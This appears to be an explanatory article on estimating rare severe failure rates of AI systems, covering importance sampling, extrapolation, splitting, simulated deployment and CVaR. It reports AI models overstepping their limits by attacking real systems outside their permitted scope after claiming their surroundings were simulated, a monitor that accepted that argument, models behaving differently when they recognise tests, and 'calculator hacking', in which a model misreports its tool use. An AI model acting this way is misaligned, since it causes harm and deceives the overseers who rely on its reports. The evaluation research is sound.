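The four incidents took place in seven runs. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, although it covers all the same incidents and one more. It is lower because the larger pool contained far more transcripts of work in which nothing similar could have happened, not because the models had become safer.

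Anthropic's follow-up tests instead measured how often the models would act this way in the situation that had led to the incidents. Its researchers built a simulated exercise with a similar configuration mistake and no solution within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

Mythos 5 usually behaved harmfully in this situation, so harmful behaviour was rare in the pool mainly because the situation was rare. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal this behaviour because, as the company acknowledges, they had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

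The models might behave better or worse on real systems than the 80% and 30% figures suggest, because they always described their surroundings as simulated before acting harmfully, and in the replica they were right. The comparison may also make the newer models look safer than they are. Anthropic built the replica around a situation in which Mythos 5 was already known to fail, and the newer models may have weak spots in situations nobody has found yet. Even so, a rate of 30% is far too high for the failures to be one-in-a-million accidents.

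### A rare situation or a rare behaviour?

A pooled failure rate combines two quantities for each kind of situation:

pooled rate = Σ (share of episodes in situation s) × (failure rate in situation s)

How often each situation arises depends on the evaluator's choice of tests and, after release, on how customers use the product. Suppose a triggering situation arises once in 100,000 test episodes. The table shows how many severe failures to expect per million episodes from three invented models as that frequency changes.

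| How often the situation arises | Fails 80% of the time there, never elsewhere | Fails 30% of the time there, never elsewhere | Fails 8 times per million in every situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (the test) | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 300 | 8 |
| 1 in 10 | 80,000 | 30,000 | 8 |

In the test, the first and third models have the same pooled failure rate. A security firm that uses the first model for hacking exercises every day could see thousands of times as many failures as the test predicted, while the third model would fail at the predicted rate. Reporting the failure rate for each situation distinguishes the two models, because the first model's rate is 80% in one situation and zero in the others.

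The two kinds of rarity also call for different tests. An evaluator can find rare behaviour by repeating ordinary prompts many times, which reversed the safety ranking of Llama and Qwen. To find failures in a rare situation, the evaluator has to write new tests. At 8 failures per million episodes, a random sample from the pool would need about 375,000 episodes for a 95% chance of including one. If a test recreated the triggering situation, two runs would have a 96% chance of catching a model that fails there 80% of the time, and ten runs would have a 97% chance of catching one that fails 30% of the time.

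A single run can mislead even in the right situation. Anthropic noted cautiously in its first report that the research model, the newest of the three, was the only one to stop when it realised that its target was real. When the researchers later replayed the episode from various points, the model usually continued its attack, so the stop may have been luck. Anthropic also first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

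It is also hard to decide which cases count as the same situation. The researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier, and never without a reminder. A report with one row for "hacking exercises with a scope reminder" would average the first two rates and hide how much the reminder's position matters.

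Finer rows each contain fewer episodes, so their rates are less reliable. An evaluator who divides the results after seeing them can also nearly always find some small category with an alarming rate. Evaluators can guard against both problems by choosing the situations in advance and stating the number of episodes in each row, but they must first think of the right situations.

The expected harm in use depends on how often a situation arises, how often the model then acts harmfully, and how often the safeguards miss it, so a failure rate by situation is not enough to predict harm. The incidents happened without the safeguards that Anthropic attaches to its released models. According to Anthropic, filters on one of those models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and a separate filter on dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two of them. But one monitor that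 read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Multiplying the model's failure rate by an average miss rate would underestimate the danger, because the safeguard is most likely to fail in the same situation as the model.

Anthropic has since added tests for these situations, including an exercise with the same kind of configuration mistake. The company expects that other gaps remain, and says it is still an open research problem to build tests that represent a model's behaviour in real use.

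## How can the rate of a rare severe failure be measured?

Even with the right prompts and a grader that recognises every fatal answer, an evaluator may need more outputs than any budget allows. If a system fails with a small probability p and the evaluator draws n independent outputs, the standard error of the measured rate, as a share of the rate itself, is about

1 / √(np)

A sample of n outputs with failure rate p contains np failures on average. To estimate p with a relative error of 10%, the evaluator has to collect about 100 failures, regardless of how many ordinary outputs the sample contains.

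| True failure rate | Outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Outputs for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion |

The middle column follows from the rule of three. A single failure proves that the system can fail, but gives little information about how often it does. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, arrive at the same ten million for a system that is right 99.999% of the time. The answers must also be graded, and a pharmacist who checked 100,000 of System B's answers at one a minute would need about 1,700 hours.

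If a failure occurs at rate p, a sample far smaller than 1/p usually contains no failures, so it can't distinguish a rate of one in 10 billion from a rate billions of times lower. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in language models, following earlier work on image recognition, and called it "low probability estimation". The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some yes-or-no property on inputs from an exactly specified source, when the property is too rare for random sampling to find. They were interested in very rare failures partly because these can become common when the inputs change, for instance when users deliberately look for prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

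### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Angell and colleagues' direct sampling, which reversed the safety ranking of Llama and Qwen, required more than three million answers per model. Even 10,000 answers to a single request give only a rough estimate of how often a rare failure occurs. If ten of them are harmful, the true rate for that request could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Importance sampling is a standard statistical method for getting the same information from fewer samples. The evaluator draws answers from a substitute model that fails more often than the target model (the one under test), then corrects for the substitution. If the substitute gives k answers x_1, …, x_k to a request, the estimate of the target's failure rate is

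(1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, p is the probability that the target gives that exact answer, and q is the probability that the substitute does. The ratio p/q is the answer's weight. A harmful answer that the substitute gives a thousand times as often as the target counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a drug with one fatal recommendation 9 times in 100,000, and with a differently worded one once in 100,000. Its failure rate on that question is 1 in 10,000. A substitute gives each of the two answers 10% of the time, so their weights are 0.00009 / 0.1 = 0.0009 and 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001. In 500 answers from the substitute, the evaluator can expect about 50 of each:

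(50 × 0.0009 + 50 × 0.0001) / 500 = 0.0001

This is the correct rate. If the evaluator had drawn the 500 answers from the chatbot itself, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no failure.

Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The reduction is much smaller than in the example because real answers are long and can be worded in many ways, so their weights vary widely. They also estimated how often models flatter users or invent facts in reply to leading questions, and the method helped most with flattery, the rarer behaviour.

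The method goes wrong when the target fails in a way that the substitute rarely does. Suppose the chatbot also gives a third fatal answer once in 10,000, but the substitute gives it only once in 100,000. That answer's weight is 0.0001 / 0.00001 = 10. If each run has 500 answers, about 199 runs in 200 will miss it and put the failure rate at half its true value. In the remaining run, that one answer will add 10/500, or two percentage points, making the estimate about 100 times too high. The average over many runs is still correct, but an evaluator normally does only one. If the substitute could never give the third answer, even the average would be too low.

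Outside testers often can't use the method because it requires the target model's probability for each answer. Angell and colleagues had the weights (the internal parameters) of every model they tested, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their leading models.

The lowest estimates are also hard to verify. The researchers estimated that one request, for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, had a 5 in a trillion chance of drawing a harmful answer from the model Phi-4. Nobody could confirm a rate that low by direct sampling. When the researchers compared their estimates with direct sampling, they left out requests that had drawn no harmful answers in 10,000 attempts.

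Such a precise figure may not be very useful, because the failure rate for one wording is a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword that request in 25 ways, with no attempt to trick Phi-4, the riskiest version had an estimated failure rate of about 1 in 670. Rewording also shifted the estimates for other requests by several orders of magnitude.

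### Sampling the prompts that tend to fail

Kim and colleagues applied the same weighting to prompts instead of answers. They turned school maths problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. A model answered each version several times, and the version counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong.

The failures clustered heavily around particular numbers. On one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. On another, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came from versions containing the number 35, which the model had trouble multiplying by 43.

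Their method looks for such clusters over ten rounds. In each round, it draws a set of versions, notes which names and numbers appear in the failures, and makes these more likely in the next round. The final estimate weights each failure by its ordinary probability divided by its new one. The researchers still drew between 10% and 50% of the final sample in the ordinary way. With a share of 10%, every version keeps at least a tenth of its ordinary chance of selection, which limits the error if the search has overlooked a kind of failure.

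The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on one template with a majority vote over 16 answers. A vote over four answers on the same template produced almost no saving. In the other combinations of model, template and vote, the saving never exceeded about 17-fold and was often below threefold. Voting helps because it removes scattered mistakes and leaves those that a model makes repeatedly. But customers usually get a single answer rather than the winner of a vote, so the failure rate they face includes the scattered mistakes.

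The estimates distinguished between models that would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but their failure rates were 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%. To apply the method to fatal medical advice, an evaluator would need to know which features of a question to vary. Only a few names and numbers vary in a maths template, whereas patients' messages could differ in almost any respect.

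The search can also find nothing. Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on very small language models, where brute force can establish the true rates. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model to measure how often it would choose a particular token next, and picked tokens with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Then they allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling was the most accurate approach overall, but if it finds no input that triggers the token, its estimate is zero, as it would be with direct sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that this happens often for the rarest tokens.

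Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need an input that triggers the failure. Just before a model chooses a token, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. The method splits each input's list into two components and combines every first component with every second one. With 65,536 inputs, this produces about 4.3 billion artificial lists. The estimate is the share of these lists that would lead to the token. The method assumes that the two components vary independently. Parulekar and Liu point out that they often don't, so the method tends to overestimate rare events.

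### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A test without a single failure can still be informative if the evaluator measures how close each prompt came to causing one. Jones and colleagues start from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it draws a harmful answer. The highest elicitation probability rises as the number of prompts grows, and they use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, to forecast how fast.

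1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Riskier prompts have higher scores.

2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.

3. In a deployment with n prompts, the riskiest prompt should have roughly the score that a share 1/n of prompts exceeds. Setting S(ψ) = 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b) / a.

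4. Convert this score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% start at an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% start at 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Shrinking it by a third again gives a forecast of −2.67 for 10,000 prompts, or about 1 in 460, and once more gives −1.78 for 100,000 prompts, or about 1 in 60. Running each of the original 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have produced no failures.

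Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. An underestimate can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

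Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error in that test was only a factor of about 1.5.

Angell and colleagues address the same gap with importance sampling, which estimates the chance of any harmful answer. They used the results for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the risk from the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. This test was easier because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first. The split was also random and each request had 25 rewordings, so most requests in the second group probably had near-copies in the first.

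This forecast works only if the line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked that over at most three orders of magnitude, but extrapolating from 1,000 test prompts to the 2.5 billion messages ChatGPT received each day in mid-2025 spans more than six. The forecast also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. A line fitted to Anthropic's pre-release hacking exercises would not have predicted the Mythos 5 incident, because none of those exercises resembled the situation that led to it.

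### Reaching the failure in stages

Splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. Suppose one prompt in ten draws an answer above some level of severity, one in ten of those prompts draws an answer above a higher level, and one in ten of those draws a severe failure. The failure rate is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

A sample of 1,000 prompts is enough to estimate each factor well, because about 100 will pass. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea as follows.

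1. They draw 1,000 prompts, score the severity of each answer, and set a threshold that the 100 most severe answers pass.

2. They make small random changes to the prompts behind those 100 answers. If the answer to a changed prompt still passes, the new prompt replaces the old one, and otherwise the old one stays. The rule for proposing changes is designed to keep prompts in proportion to their original probabilities. This continues until there are 1,000 prompts again, all above the threshold.

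3. They raise the threshold so that only 100 of the new set pass, and repeat until the next threshold would reach the target.

Researchers looked at two wasteful behaviours, writing more than 20,000 tokens and repeating the same phrases endlessly. They scored repetition from 0 to 1 and counted an answer as a failure if it reached 0.99. For the model Qwen3-14B, the thresholds were 0.38, 0.57 and 0.65. A tenth of the answers in each set passed its threshold, and 41% of the last set reached 0.99. The estimated failure rate was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.00041. This estimate took 3,700 answers. Direct sampling would have found one or two failures in that many.

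In four settings, Eshra and colleagues repeated the procedure five times and compared the average with an estimate from direct sampling. All four averages fell within the 95% range of the direct estimate. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events, which they could not check by direct sampling.

The method needs only prompts and answers, so it works on commercial models whose weights are secret. At the highest reasoning setting tested for each model, GPT-5.4 wrote more than 20,000 tokens in response to about 1.3% of prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in response to 0.034%. But the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude, which may partly explain its lower rate.

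These percentages describe prompts that hardly anyone would type. A program draws random numbers and converts them into a string of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small auxiliary model. This source of prompts is exact and repeatable, which suits comparisons between models, but the resulting figures have little to do with ordinary use. Phi-4-reasoning, for example, had a 100% failure rate because it exceeded 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts it received. Changing the auxiliary model can also change the results by up to two orders of magnitude. The rate of endless repetition for Qwen3.8-27B was 5.0% with one auxiliary model and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore call their figures reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

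Splitting also needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure. Length and repetition can be scored this way, but a fatal dose might not be. If a grader can only mark answers as fatal or not, there are no intermediate thresholds and the method becomes direct sampling. Grading doses by their distance from the correct one would provide intermediate thresholds, but prompts that produce slightly wrong doses may not resemble those that produce fatal ones.

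Parulekar and Liu get around this by splitting on a model's activations, where the score is how close the model comes to choosing the target token. Their results on Wu and Hilton's small models raise the question of which errors an evaluator should fear. Wu and Hilton had scored estimates with a formula in which p is the true rate and q is the estimate:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Parulekar and Liu devised a version of the loss that stays finite and lets the user choose how much more heavily to count underestimates. When both kinds of error counted about equally, splitting usually did better than recombining activations. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombining activations could do better because it tends to overestimate. A hospital worried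 about fatal doses would have reason to prefer recombining activations, unless the overestimates led it to reject systems that are safe enough.

### Replaying real conversations

None of these methods provides a realistic set of prompts. OpenAI has tried to obtain one from its own users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. After the release, the same graders checked real conversations with the new model, so the researchers could check their predictions.

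OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before.

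The predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that its rates would equal the previous model's, though they were better for most of the behaviours that changed substantially. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between their sampling pipeline (the software that generates the replies) and ChatGPT's. They calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly.

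Tools are another problem, especially for agents, because an unreleased model acting on live systems during a test could cause the harm the test was meant to predict. In a separate experiment with coding agents, another model simulated the tools. When the simulating model had access to the original run, the code and records of earlier tool use, a judge model could no longer distinguish simulated runs from real ones.

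Replaying conversations is still direct sampling, so it has the same limit. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 12,500 times a day.

For misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, the limit is higher, at about one in 35,000. Williams and colleagues assume that their automatic search will detect a new behaviour if it appears at least ten times in the sample of roughly 700,000 replies. A behaviour that appears 20 times on average, or once in 35,000 replies, has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times in a sample. The search did find calculator hacking when they ran it on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced the behaviour. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this is only weak evidence of how well the search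 would find something rare.

They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They propose skewing the sample towards conversations where failures are more likely, which produces an enriched sample, and then correcting for the skew. This amounts to importance sampling on real conversations. Suppose 1% of conversations concern drug doses, and the model gives fatal advice in one in 1,000 of these and never elsewhere. An ordinary sample of 100,000 conversations would include about 1,000 on doses and one failure. If half of the sample were about doses instead, it would contain around 50 failures. Multiplying the failure rate among the dose conversations, 50 in 50,000, by their 1% share of real use gives the correct overall rate of one in 100,000. However, the other 99% of real conversations make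 up only half of the enriched sample, so a failure among them is harder to find.

The sample also excluded business accounts, programs that connect to the models directly, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. For example, it would not have included a chatbot that a hospital built on GPT-5.4.

Few outsiders can repeat the exercise with private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulation identified the better of two models 64% of the time. An independent auditor could get a rough idea of common failures this way, but 100,000 conversations are too few to measure rare ones.

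### The judge and the prompts

Each of these methods counts what a judge flags, so more sampling can't correct a judge's mistakes. If one answer in 100,000 is fatal and the judge also flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the measured rate will be about 11 times the true rate. If the judge can't recognise a certain kind of failure, the measured rate for that kind will be zero, whatever the method or sample size. Some of the graders that Williams and colleagues used also rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception. If future models reason less openly, the measured rate of deception could fall even if the true rate doesn't.

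The evaluator also has to justify the choice of prompts. Replayed conversations suit a company that wants to know what its current customers will experience, but not one that expects new customers or gives the model new tools. Another advantage of realistic prompts is that models seldom identify them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of runs from conventional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, conventional prompts could give a misleadingly low failure rate, however precise the estimate.

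Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate failure rates efficiently over prompts that resemble everyday use. They used openly harmful requests and leading questions instead, because failures on ordinary prompts are too rare to check against direct sampling. The same difficulty affects importance sampling, extrapolation and splitting. Evaluators most need these methods when failures are too rare to count directly, which is also when researchers cannot verify the estimates.

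## How do CVaR and similar objectives weigh the worst outcomes?

Someone deciding whether to choose a system has to judge how much its failures should count, even when the failure rate is known. The mean gives every output the same weight, while conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the scores of only a chosen share of the worst outputs, such as the worst 5%.

### The quantile and the tail average

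Suppose we rank a system's outputs from worst to best and mark off the worst share, α. The score at the boundary is the α-quantile. If Z is the score of a random output, the quantile is

q_α = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α

Banks calculate the same kind of boundary for their losses and call it value at risk (VaR). The quantile shows where the tail begins, but not how bad the outcomes inside it are. System B's 1% quantile is 7.2, because 99.9% of its answers score 7.2. The quantile would still be 7.2 if the fatal answer scored −1,000 instead of 0.

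CVaR averages the outcomes in the tail. When scores vary smoothly, it equals the average of all scores below the quantile. This formula fails for System B, which has only two possible scores. Its answers below the quantile, 7.2, average 0, and its answers at or below 7.2 average 7.193, which is the mean of all its answers. The worst 1% of 1,000 answers consists of one fatal answer scoring 0 and nine ordinary answers scoring 7.2, so the correct CVaR is 9 × 7.2 / 10 = 6.48.

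Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, give a general formula that handles both cases:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/α) × E[(η − Z)⁺] }

Here η is a trial cut-off. The term (η − Z)⁺ is how far an output's score falls below the cut-off, or zero if it scores higher. E averages this shortfall over all outputs, including those with none, and dividing by α gives the shortfall per output in the tail. For System B at 1%, a cut-off of 7.2 gives an average shortfall of 0.001 × 7.2 = 0.0072. Dividing by 0.01 gives 0.72, and subtracting that from the cut-off gives 6.48. A cut-off of 7.0 gives only 6.3, and a cut-off of 8 gives about −73.

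The best cut-off η is always the α-quantile. Raising η by a small step adds that step to the total, but it increases the shortfall of every output below η, which lowers the total. Overall, the total rises until the share of outputs below η reaches α.

The formula comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999). They wrote it for losses, so the worst outcomes are the highest values and the formula takes a minimum instead of a maximum. They assumed smooth distributions at first, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) extended the theory to distributions like System B's. The formula is useful in practice because one can adjust the system and the cut-off together, without first working out where the tail begins.

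### Why finance moved away from the quantile

Value at risk can rate two portfolios held together as riskier than the sum of their separate risks. This violates subadditivity, one of four properties that *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed a sensible measure should have. Suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing $100. At the 5% level, each loan has a value at risk of zero. But the chance that at least one of them fails is 7.8%, so the pair has a value at risk of $100. CVaR gives $80 for each loan and about $103 for the pair, which is less than the $160 sum.

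This objection may matter little in practice. *Subadditivity re–examined* found that value at risk is subadditive in most practical applications, and concluded that coherence alone is no reason to adopt a more complicated measure.

A more serious defect is that a quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are, and this mattered to regulators after the 2008 financial crisis. *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), a proposal from the Basel Committee, which sets international capital standards for banks, criticised value at risk for failing to capture tail risk and said the existing rules had given banks an incentive to take such risks. The Committee chose instead to use expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, calculated over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. BIS's *Revised market risk framework* (2017) records that the January 2016 standards made this change for banks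 that calculate requirements with their own models. However, few trading desks may end up using those models, even after a further reform (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

An AI developer who used a quantile as a release target would have the same incentive as the banks, because once severe failures are rarer than the chosen share, making them worse doesn't change the quantile.

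### CVaR on Systems A and B

System A's answers all score 7.0, so its CVaR is 7.0 whatever share of the worst answers is averaged. System B's CVaR depends on that share, how often the system fails and what score a failure gets.

| Worst share | System A | System B | B if it failed once in 100,000 | B if its failure scored −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 7.0 | 7.193 | 7.200 | 6.19 |
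| 5% | 7.0 | 7.056 | 7.199 | −12.9 |
| 1% | 7.0 | 6.48 | 7.193 | −93.5 |
| 0.1% | 7.0 | 0 | 7.128 | −1,000 |

Over the worst 5% of outputs, System B still scores better than System A. The two score the same over the worst 3.6%, and B scores worse over any smaller share. The 3.6% tail contains one fatal answer for every 35 ordinary ones, the same mixture as in the break-even batch of 36.

A failure much rarer than the chosen share is therefore diluted in the tail's average, just as it was in the overall mean. If B failed once in 100,000 outputs, its CVaR at 1% would be 7.193, the same as its mean when it fails once in 1,000. A would score higher only if the hospital averaged over less than the worst 0.036% of answers.

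Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result. If a system gets less than its best possible score x* with a probability below α, then

CVaR_α = (mean − (1 − α) × x*) / α

For System B, CVaR at 5% is (7.1928 − 0.95 × 7.2) / 0.05 = 7.056. In this case, CVaR rises and falls with the mean, so two versions of System B with the same top score of 7.2 would rank in the same order on either measure.

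When failures are this rare, CVaR has the same effect as taking the mean after multiplying each failure's shortfall by 1/α. On the hospital's scale, setting α to 5% is equivalent to rescoring the fatal answer from 0 to about −137 and taking the ordinary mean. B still leads at that score, and loses its lead only when the fatal answer scores below −193. Setting α to 1% is equivalent to a score of about −713, which is low enough for B to lose its lead.

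But on a capped scale, the multiplication applies to every answer that scores 0, whether it is fatal or merely useless. Suppose System A gave a harmless but useless answer once in 200 outputs. Its CVaR at 1% would be 3.5, far below B's 6.48, and the hospital would choose B, the system that recommends fatal doses. A tail objective needs, even more than the mean does, a scale that scores severe failures well below minor ones, because it depends almost entirely on the lowest scores.

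CVaR also depends on which outputs are ranked together. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of RLHF that takes the worst share of answers to each prompt separately, then averages the results over prompts. If System B's failures can happen on any prompt, this gives the same result as ranking all the outputs together. But like worst-at-k, this method does little to expose a prompt on which the system always fails. If B fails every time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, its CVaR is 0 on that prompt and 7.2 on the rest, whatever share is used, and the average over prompts is again 7.193. Ranking all the outputs together would give 6.48 for the worst 1%.

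### From the mean to the strict worst case

CVaR with a share of 100% is the mean. As the share shrinks towards zero, it approaches the strict worst case, which judges a system only by its worst possible output. Between these extremes there is another common rule, the chance constraint, which limits how often an output may fall below some acceptable score z₀:

P(Z < z₀) ≤ δ

The table lists the four from least to most sensitive to the tail, using 1% as the share for both CVaR and the chance constraint.

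| Objective | Result for Systems A and B | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 7.0 against 7.193 | B |
| Highest mean, if at most 1% of outputs score below 5 | Both qualify, since B is below 5 only 0.1% of the time | B |
| Highest CVaR at 1% | 7.0 against 6.48 | A |
| Highest worst case | 7.0 against 0 | A |

The chance constraint comes before CVaR because it counts bad outputs without measuring how bad they are. Any system with a CVaR of at least 5 at 1% must also meet the constraint, but a system can meet the constraint with a much lower CVaR. System B would still meet it if its fatal answer scored −1,000, which would lower its CVaR to −93.5. This order holds only when both measures use the same share of outputs, since a much tighter chance constraint, such as 0.05%, would exclude System B.

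Nobody has to choose a single point on this line. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, steer an image generator with a weighted mix:

(1 − λ) × mean + λ × CVaR

With CVaR at 1%, System A scores higher on the mix once λ exceeds about 27%. Such mixes are examples of spectral risk measures, which give more weight to worse outcomes across the whole range instead of weighting all tail outcomes equally. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) applies these measures to reinforcement learning.

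### Learning from a few outputs

An evaluator estimates CVaR from n outputs by replacing the average in the formula with a sample average. Each output in the tail then counts 1/α times as much as it would in a mean, and the other outputs affect the result only by helping to set the cut-off. With 500 outputs and α = 1%, the estimate is the average of the five worst scores.

For System B, this estimate is never close to the true value of 6.48. A sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no failures, in which case the estimate is 7.2. With one failure it is 5.76, and with two it is 4.32. B would therefore score higher than A in 61% of samples, even though B's true CVaR is lower.

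At this sample size, the standard error of B's CVaR is about 1.0, a hundred times that of its mean. The hospital would need about 7,700 graded answers from B to reduce the CVaR's standard error to 0.26, half the gap between the two systems.

Grading errors also affect CVaR more than the mean. If a rater misreads one of System A's 500 answers and scores it 0, A's mean falls by 0.014, but its estimated CVaR drops from 7.0 to 5.6. That would put A behind B in any sample where B had one failure and the rater caught it. Equal rates of false alarms would leave the ranking of A and B unchanged in a large enough sample, but a single mistake can determine the ranking in a small one. It therefore helps to have a second expert check the few outputs that make up the tail.

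For agents, each sample is a whole episode and may take many model calls. Bourigault and colleagues reduce the computation needed by restarting an agent from chosen points instead of always running full episodes. They use a small pilot to estimate which steps create the most uncertainty about the tail, then devote most of the remaining budget to those steps. In a simple simulated cliff-walking task, this reduced the mean squared error by 76% compared with complete runs on the same budget.

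The pilot can miss a rare outcome, and the method then takes too few samples at the step that matters most. In tests on language models that repeatedly reviewed their own answers, the basic version did worse than an even spread of samples for two of the six models. The problem went away in both cases when the basic version was blended with a plan based on how often the agent reaches each step. On financial calculations, where errors were mostly rarer than the chosen 10%, a plan designed for estimating the mean worked as well as the method or better, as the theorem predicts.

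### A plan that changes midway

Another difficulty affects agents that make a series of decisions. Suppose an agent handles orders, and in 5% of episodes the payment system fails midway. Other episodes score 7. When the system fails, the agent can cancel the order, which scores 2, or retry the payment. Retrying scores 4 in 80% of cases and 0 in the other 20%, when the customer pays twice. The developer wants the highest CVaR at 10%.

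Before the episode starts, the worst 10% consists of all the episodes with trouble and an equal number without it. Retrying scores 3.2 on average, so a plan to retry has a CVaR of (3.2 + 7) / 2 = 5.1. A plan to cancel has a CVaR of (2 + 7) / 2 = 4.5, so the agent should plan to retry.

Now suppose the payment system has just failed. If the agent applies the same rule to the outcomes that are still possible, the worst 10% of retries all score 0, while cancelling guarantees a score of 2. The agent therefore cancels instead of retrying as planned, even though the plan already allowed for this failure.

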